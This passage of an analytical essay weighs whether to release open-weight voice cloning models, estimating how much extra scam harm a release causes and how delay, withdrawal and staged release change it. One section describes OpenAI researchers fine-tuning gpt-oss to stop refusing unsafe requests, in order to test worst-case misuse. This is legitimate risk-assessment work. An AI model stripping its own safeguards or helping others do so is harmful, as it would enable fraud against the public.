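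Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS on August 25, 2025, mainly for long recordings with several speakers. On September 5, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company removed the code because it had discovered people using the model in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. It did not say how they had used it or how many people were involved. An earlier version of the project page, preserved in ivanrdg's copy of *VibeVoice*, said Microsoft had disabled the project until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible", a condition no developer could meet for a model that people had already downloaded.

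VibeVoice remained available after its code was taken down. Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of the smaller version in 2026. The larger version was also still available, and Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* describes a copy adapted to a standard software library, which makes it easier to use. Jin and colleagues included VibeVoice among the 18 open models they tested.

The larger version's documentation forbids impersonation without recorded consent. It also lists safeguards, including an audible disclaimer, a watermark and request logs for detecting abuse, but whoever runs a copy controls these safeguards, as with any open model.

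Microsoft was more cautious with its next speech model, a real-time version released in December 2025 that starts speaking after about 300 milliseconds. It came with preset voices in a processed form that users could not easily replace with their own clips. Microsoft said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and speed up the first words, and asked people who wanted other voices to contact the team. Earlier work on extracting voice styles from a similar partial release suggests that the restriction may slow down skilled users without stopping them.

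### How much delay is worth

If another developer will publish an equally good model anyway, withholding prevents harm only until then. The value of the delay depends on how many others could build such a model and how likely each is to publish it. Suppose *k* other developers each have a 1% chance of publishing an equivalent in any given month. The chance that none of them does so in a month is

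$$q=0.99^k$$

If the new model would cause *u* of extra harm each month, and an equivalent open model would remove all of that uplift, the expected harm averted in the first year is

$$u\,(1+q+q^2+\dots+q^{11})=u\times\frac{1-q^{12}}{1-q}$$

The first month counts in full, and each later month counts only if nobody has published by then. With the example's uplift of $11,000 a year, the monthly uplift *u* is about $917.

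| Other capable developers | Chance that at least one publishes in a month | Expected months of delay in the first year | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 11.4 | $10,400 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.2 | $8,500 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.3 | $6,700 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2.5 | $2,300 |

Withholding a model therefore averts much more harm when its developer is well ahead than when it has many close competitors, and withholding a model that only matches what is already public causes almost no delay. If five of ten competitors agreed to withhold their models too, the harm averted would rise from $6,700 to $8,500, as the second and third rows show. Such an agreement would be fragile, because the delay would end for everyone if one developer broke it.

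Competitors' releases are not independent, because one company's release encourages others and a published method can improve every competitor's chances of building a comparable model. Meta's paper on Voicebox may have shortened the delay that withholding the weights was meant to create.

Delaying a release also helps only if defenders use the time. Many institutions kept relying on voice checks after OpenAI encouraged banks to drop them in its preview. Detector makers can make better use of a delay because the developer can give them labelled clips before releasing the model.

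### Friction for unskilled users

Withholding a tool can make it harder to use even when people can still get it. After Microsoft removed the VibeVoice code, anyone who wanted to use it had to find a copy, judge whether it was safe and work out how to run it. This would hardly slow a skilled programmer, but someone with no technical experience might give up or pay for a hosted service that records their payment.

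Making a model harder to get reduces the volume effect most, because it mainly stops people who were not already committing fraud with such tools. In the running example, an open release leads to 200 new attempts and causes 500 existing ones to switch to the released model. Suppose the developer withdraws the model but copies remain, and the extra trouble of finding one stops 100 of the new attempts (half) and 100 of the switches (a fifth).

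| | Quality effect | Volume effect | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | $5,000 | $6,000 | $11,000 |
| Withdrawn, with copies online | $4,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |

Nobody has measured how much withdrawing a voice model reduces misuse. Any reduction could shrink quickly, because one person can package a copy with a simple interface that makes it easy for everyone else to use. Comparing downloads of official and unofficial copies before and after a withdrawal would at least show whether use fell, although the counts could not distinguish fraudsters from legitimate users such as podcasters.

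A hosted service adds friction, keeps records, and can suspend an account, as ElevenLabs reportedly did after the New Hampshire robocall. Records don't prevent a user's first crime, but they can help prevent a repeat and make prosecution easier. Their value depends on whether the service knows who its customers are, since an account opened with an invented name and a new email address may not help investigators identify anyone.

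### What withholding costs

The main argument against withholding a model is that it is certain to deprive honest users of a tool, while the harm it prevents is uncertain. OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine included several uses that wider access would have spread. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Another partner, Dimagi, used it to give community health workers feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.

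These partners did get access, which weakens the objection. A hosted service with consent checks can serve most patients and charities, as long as the company accepts them as customers and keeps the service running. Withholding a model most hurts people whom no company finds profitable to serve, such as speakers of small languages. A new open model might be their first good tool, so both the benefit and the misuse uplift could be largest among them.

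Research is harder to do with a hosted model. Jin and colleagues tested only open models, which other researchers can rerun under the same conditions. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Developers can reduce this problem by giving selected researchers the weights under contract, though each extra copy raises the chance of a leak.

The strongest argument for starting with restricted access is that the developer can change its mind later. OpenAI moved from preset voices to trusted partners to eligible customers over about two years, and could have stopped at any stage. Microsoft tried to restrict a model it had already published and could not, because access to a published model can't be withdrawn. A developer who is unsure how much uplift a model would cause therefore gains something by waiting, provided the model is better than existing tools. If it is only as good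 as several open models, waiting protects almost nobody, and the case for withholding it would have to rest on ease of use.

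## A worked estimate, and the decisions it can support

As an example of the whole calculation, suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of an English cloning model that sounds a little better than existing tools and is easier to use. The estimate below covers only distress scams against people in the United States.

Nobody has counted these calls or measured how often they succeed. The uplift formula can do without both numbers if there is an estimate of *H*, the harm that distress scams already cause each year (the number of attempts times the success rate times the average loss). Let *g* be the proportion by which the new model raises the success rate, and *n* the number of new attempts as a share of the existing number. With *a* still the share of existing attempts that switch to the new model, the formula becomes

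$$\text{Uplift}=H\times\left[\,a\,g+n\,(1+g)\,\right]$$

The term *ag* gives the quality effect, and *n*(1 + *g*) gives the volume effect.

### Filling in the formula

The FBI put reported losses to distress scams at about $5 million in 2025. In Gallup's survey, 20% of people who had lost $2,000 or more to a scam told the FTC or federal law enforcement, and 7% of all victims told federal law enforcement. Dividing $5 million by these shares gives a true loss of $25 million or $71 million. Neither share fits exactly, because the first includes reports to the FTC and the second includes victims of smaller losses. Using the 11% estimated earlier for large losses reported to federal law enforcement would give $45 million.

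The other inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existing attempts that switch, *a* | 25% | None |
| Rise in success rate, *g* | 10% | Close to the 13% that a perfect clone could add in the earlier payment example |
| New attempts, *n* | 25% of the present number | None; set equal to *a* so that neither effect gets a head start |

| | If victims report 20% of losses | If victims report 7% of losses |
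|---|---|---|
| Present harm | $25 million | $71 million |
| Quality effect | $0.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Volume effect | $6.9 million | $19.6 million |
| Uplift per year | $7.5 million | $21.4 million |

If each victim lost $30,000, the average for AI-related complaints in the FBI's confidence and romance category, the release would create about 250 to 710 more victims a year.

The volume effect is 11 times the quality effect, even though the example assumes as many new calls as switched ones. The release adds only a tenth to the successes of scammers who switch tools, but it accounts for every success of people who start making scam calls because of it.

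The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the $7.5 million estimate.

| Input | Lower case | Uplift | Higher case | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that switch | 5% | $7.0 million | 75% | $8.8 million |
| Rise in success rate | 0% | $6.3 million | 30% | $10.0 million |
| Share of losses that victims report | 20% | $7.5 million | 7% | $21.4 million |
| New calls that replace an equally harmful fraud | 50% | $4.1 million | 0% | $7.5 million |
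| New attempts | 0% | $0.6 million | 100% | $28.1 million |

The number of new attempts is the input that matters most and has the least evidence behind it. My ranges are judgements, and a narrower range for new attempts would shrink the last row. Even so, the volume effect would equal the quality effect if new attempts reached only 2.3% of the present number. The uplift ranges from zero, with every input at its lower value, to $109 million a year, with every input at its higher value.

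The FBI's $5 million may also cover only calls with cloned voices, in which case the estimate leaves out scammers who imitate relatives without any software. Suppose they cause another $25 million of harm, and the new model is easy enough to use that a tenth of them adopt it. The earlier payment example implies that their success rate would roughly double, which would add about $2.5 million to the uplift, four times the original quality effect.

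Ease of use therefore deserves at least as much attention as voice quality. Suppose a model that is hard to install is used in 5% of existing attempts, raises their success rate by 10% and brings in no new scammers. With present harm at $25 million a year, its uplift is $125,000 a year. A phone app that sounds no better than existing tools but increases attempts by 25% adds $6.25 million a year, or 50 times as much.

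A developer could ask fraud investigators to estimate the new attempts, but would need a way to tell whether they were examining the numbers or just agreeing with them. Murray and colleagues tried a useful check when a cybersecurity expert reviewed their risk estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them to him. They also set the baseline from past frequencies and case studies before estimating what AI adds, the same order used here.

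Another approach is to ask how many new attempts would make the release a mistake. Suppose the weights bring benefits worth $5 million a year to honest users, which is an invented figure. The harm exceeds the benefit if

$$n>\frac{5/H-a\,g}{1+g}$$

with *H* in millions of dollars. The threshold is a 16% rise in attempts if present harm is $25 million, and 4% if it is $71 million. An investigator may be able to judge whether a 4% rise is plausible without being able to name the most likely figure.

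### What six months of delay is worth

If an equivalent model appears six months later and the harm builds up evenly, withholding the model prevents only half a year of uplift, or about $3.8 million to $10.7 million. If the release would have brought in no new scammers, the saving is only $0.3 million to $0.9 million.

Honest users also wait six months and lose $2.5 million of the invented benefit. If the model does more harm than good each year, withholding it is therefore better whether the delay lasts one month or five years, and the length changes only how much is at stake. In practice, a short delay can still not be worth the expense, because the costs of building a hosted service or negotiating with partners do not shrink with the delay.

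### A release that rested on tests

OpenAI made a much more thorough attempt to measure marginal risk before it published its open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers used "malicious fine-tuning" to try to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

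"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars of computing power, who could not build a large language model from scratch but could keep training a published one. The researchers rewarded an open-weight model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

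The researchers compared the results with those of three open models from other companies and o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and scored lower on the others. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an open rival, DeepSeek R1, with a browser. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

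OpenAI's safety rules define "High" capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach this level even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model would add a small amount of biological capability, and their results contributed to the decision to release it.

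The comparison has a bias that makes this conclusion safer. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what attackers could already do and overstated gpt-oss's lead. The uncertainty is still considerable because some scores have margins of error several points wide.

A voice developer could copy most of this design and remove the bias. Fine-tuning a voice model on one speaker is cheap, so the developer can also fine-tune the best substitutes and compare all the models after fine-tuning. The developer should assume the attacker is a fraudster with a home computer, though, since very few people would spend millions of dollars to improve a distress scam.

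The conclusion would transfer less well. OpenAI could point to a capability level that its model had not reached, but voice cloning has no agreed level of this kind, and existing clones are already good enough for fraud. The tests also left out how many people would use the model, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that factors such as how easy it is to run or fine-tune could affect marginal risk. This may matter less for biological weapons, which few people want to make, than for phone fraud. If a voice developer found that its model was exactly as good as the best substitute, the $7.5 million estimate would fall only to $6.3 million.

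### Official advice on marginal risk

The main US government study of open weights is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. President Biden ordered the study in October 2023, and the agency received 332 public comments.

NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or smaller AI models, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It therefore advised the government to monitor the risks, with indicators and thresholds chosen in advance and a set of possible responses for each threshold.

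Most research examines models that are already public, so, as NTIA points out, evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release. NTIA suggests watching the leading closed models for early warning and tracking how long open models take to catch up.

This advice fits voice cloning badly. The study excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while a voice cloning model can work with 100 million. NTIA acknowledged that excluding highly capable small models was a limitation, and noted that people can make deepfake videos on a personal computer. It also classed voice cloning as social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information), and thought that open weights might add more to social engineering and phishing than to other cyber risks in the near term.

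President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open models. The NTIA study therefore did not lead to a threshold that a voice developer could use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* advises developers to evaluate the risks before releasing open weights, including what people could do after fine-tuning the model and removing its protections. It also describes estimates of marginal risk as complex and dependent on context. Its account of withdrawal is slightly more encouraging than Microsoft's experience with VibeVoice might suggest. When a hosting site removes a model, motivated attackers can still find copies, but many casual ones face a significant barrier. This supports treating new attempts by unskilled people separately from those by organised criminals.

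### Small steps and total harm

Small uplifts can add up quickly. Suppose distress scams cause $25 million of harm a year, and each new model raises that by 5%, which its developer considers small. After 10 releases the annual harm is about $41 million, and after 20 it is about $66 million. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 called this a "boiling frog" scenario.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes comparing new open releases with earlier ones as a "slippery slope" and bad risk management. Even Wallace and colleagues, whose study relies on such comparisons, warn that a series of open releases could raise risk to dangerous levels without any single large jump.

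Harm can also grow when several developers each estimate their own uplift at zero. Suppose three developers have equivalent voice models ready, and releasing any one of the models would add $7.5 million of harm a year. Each developer expects the other two to publish, so each estimates that its own release adds nothing. All three publish, and annual harm rises by $7.5 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of this problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

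Companies already use comparisons of this kind. In October 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues) found that at least six of the thirteen companies with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its protections if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI promised to do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce the change. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could verify this, since it would have to know what protections its competitor uses. They also note that an aircraft manufacturer could not easily persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a rival's planes had killed more people.

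A developer needs the concept of marginal risk to tell whether withholding a model would prevent any harm. Some critics want to abandon it altogether, and the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. Most proposed solutions keep marginal risk and add a limit on total risk.

One such limit is a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. A fixed baseline makes slow growth in risk visible. However, it would also attribute to the twentieth developer harm that the first nineteen caused, and withholding the twentieth model might prevent none of that harm.

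Another is a cumulative budget. If *H*₀ is the harm in the starting year, *H*ₖ the harm after *k* releases, and *U*ᵢ the uplift from release *i*, then, as long as nothing else changes,

$$H_k-H_0=U_1+U_2+\dots+U_k$$

A regulator or an industry group could cap this sum at, say, $10 million a year. The hypothetical release would use $7.5 million of the cap, and an equivalent model published later would use almost nothing. The sum works only if somebody counts the releases in order of publication. In the example with three developers, the full $7.5 million would count against whoever publishes first.

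Formal risk budgets exist in research, but for a different purpose. *CENTRY* (2026) sets limits for the components of a single AI system and updates its risk estimates while the system runs. A budget for voice models would have to cover companies in several countries, and nobody has the authority to run one. It would also depend on uncertain uplift estimates. If each could be three times too high or too low, a developer could easily choose figures that fit within the limit.

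Joint commitments address the problem of simultaneous release more directly. If the three developers agreed to withhold their models, they would prevent the full $7.5 million a year until someone else released an equivalent. Such agreements are fragile, so they are most useful where few developers have a comparable model, as may be true for some languages.

For voice cloning, the warning about small steps probably applies more to the number of scam attempts than to the quality of the clones. Listeners already accept good English clones nearly as often as real recordings, so twenty further improvements cannot each make scams 5% more successful. Cheaper and simpler tools, however, could keep attracting new scammers for longer. I think a developer should report both the uplift over existing tools, which bears on whether to withhold this model, and the total growth since a fixed year, which bears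 on how urgently banks, phone companies and governments need to improve their defences.

### Rules for deciding under weak evidence

A developer could publish unless someone shows that the uplift is large, or withhold unless someone shows that it is small. With the evidence available for voice cloning, the first rule nearly always leads to publishing and the second to withholding.

Fraud records would rarely reveal even a large uplift. If the release added $7.5 million in losses and victims reported 20% of them, the FBI would record an extra $1.5 million, too little to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes in the wider category. A developer who requires proof of harm before withholding a model would therefore release even one that created hundreds of new victims.

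A developer could not easily show that the uplift is small, either. Tests can establish that a model is no better than its substitutes, but they cannot rule out that its release would prompt new attempts at misuse. A strict version of the rule would therefore block even a model that adds no uplift. Choosing between these rules mainly means deciding who bears the burden when evidence is missing.

The developer can instead weight the possible outcomes by their probability. Suppose the benefit is $5 million a year, and the uplift is either $0.6 million (no new attempts) or $21.4 million (many new attempts and heavy under-reporting). Publishing does more good than harm on average if the chance of the higher figure is below 21%. The developer can only guess that chance, but at least has to state the guess to do the calculation.

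Publishing in stages can improve on either choice if it produces new evidence. Suppose that no equivalent model will appear for two years and that there is a 25% chance the uplift is $21.4 million. The table compares each option's total net benefit over those two years. In the staged option, the developer runs a six-month trial with the model hosted, learns which uplift figure is right, and publishes the weights only if the uplift is small. For simplicity, the trial itself has no benefits or harms.

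| Decision | Net benefit if uplift is $0.6 million a year | Net benefit if uplift is $21.4 million a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $8.8 million | −$32.8 million | −$1.6 million |
| Withhold for two years | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Six-month trial, then decide | $6.6 million | $0 | $5.0 million |

The advantage comes from being able to stop. It shrinks to about $1.9 million if the trial misses a dangerous model half the time, and disappears if an equivalent model will appear within six months.

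### Staged release and conditions for stopping

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in stages during 2019. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to produce misleading text at scale. It published bigger versions in May and August. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University researchers had published a replica of the full model in August, so the staged release delayed public access to an equivalent by about six months.

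GPT-2's staged release differed from a hosted trial because OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it had published it. Stopping in May would have kept the larger versions private but left the smaller ones in circulation. A voice developer gets more control by starting with a hosted service.

More recently, the Chinese company Z.AI followed this order when it released its language model GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write. Selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, then Z.AI gave more people access through a hosted service, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

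Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer publishes a green model's weights in full, restricts or stages the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one. The zone depends on how much harm the model and modified versions of it could cause, and on how well society can withstand that harm. A voice model might therefore move from yellow to green after banks stop accepting voices as identification. The framework covers only the most capable general-purpose models, and its zones have no numerical limits for voice fraud, so the developer of a voice model would have to set its own.

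The conditions for a hosted trial of the hypothetical model might be as follows. The developer should publish them before the trial begins, because it will be tempted to explain away bad results once it has customers.

| What the developer monitors | What would change the plan | Input it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Success against verifiers and listeners, compared with fine-tuned substitutes | A lead above a limit set in advance | *g* |
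| Attempts to clone people without consent, and requests for known scam scripts | A share of accounts above a limit set in advance | *n* |
| Open models from other developers | An equivalent model appears, so further delay prevents little | Length of the delay |
| Progress on detectors trained with the developer's clips | Detectors still miss most of the model's speech | *g*, where a detector checks the call |

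*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists staged deployment among the areas that still need research. Voice models need this research because a hosted trial with consent checks discourages the fraudsters whose behaviour the developer wants to learn about, and some who would run a private copy will never open an account.

The trial also has to be large. Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 randomly chosen accounts and finds no attempted fraud. By a standard rule, the highest plausible share of fraudsters is about 3 divided by the number reviewed, or 0.3%. If 100,000 people then download the weights, up to 300 of them could be fraudsters. If each carries out one extra successful $30,000 scam a year, the harm is $9 million, more than the central estimate of $7.5 million. To rule out an uplift above $1 million on the same assumptions, the developer would have to review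 about 9,000 accounts and find no fraud.
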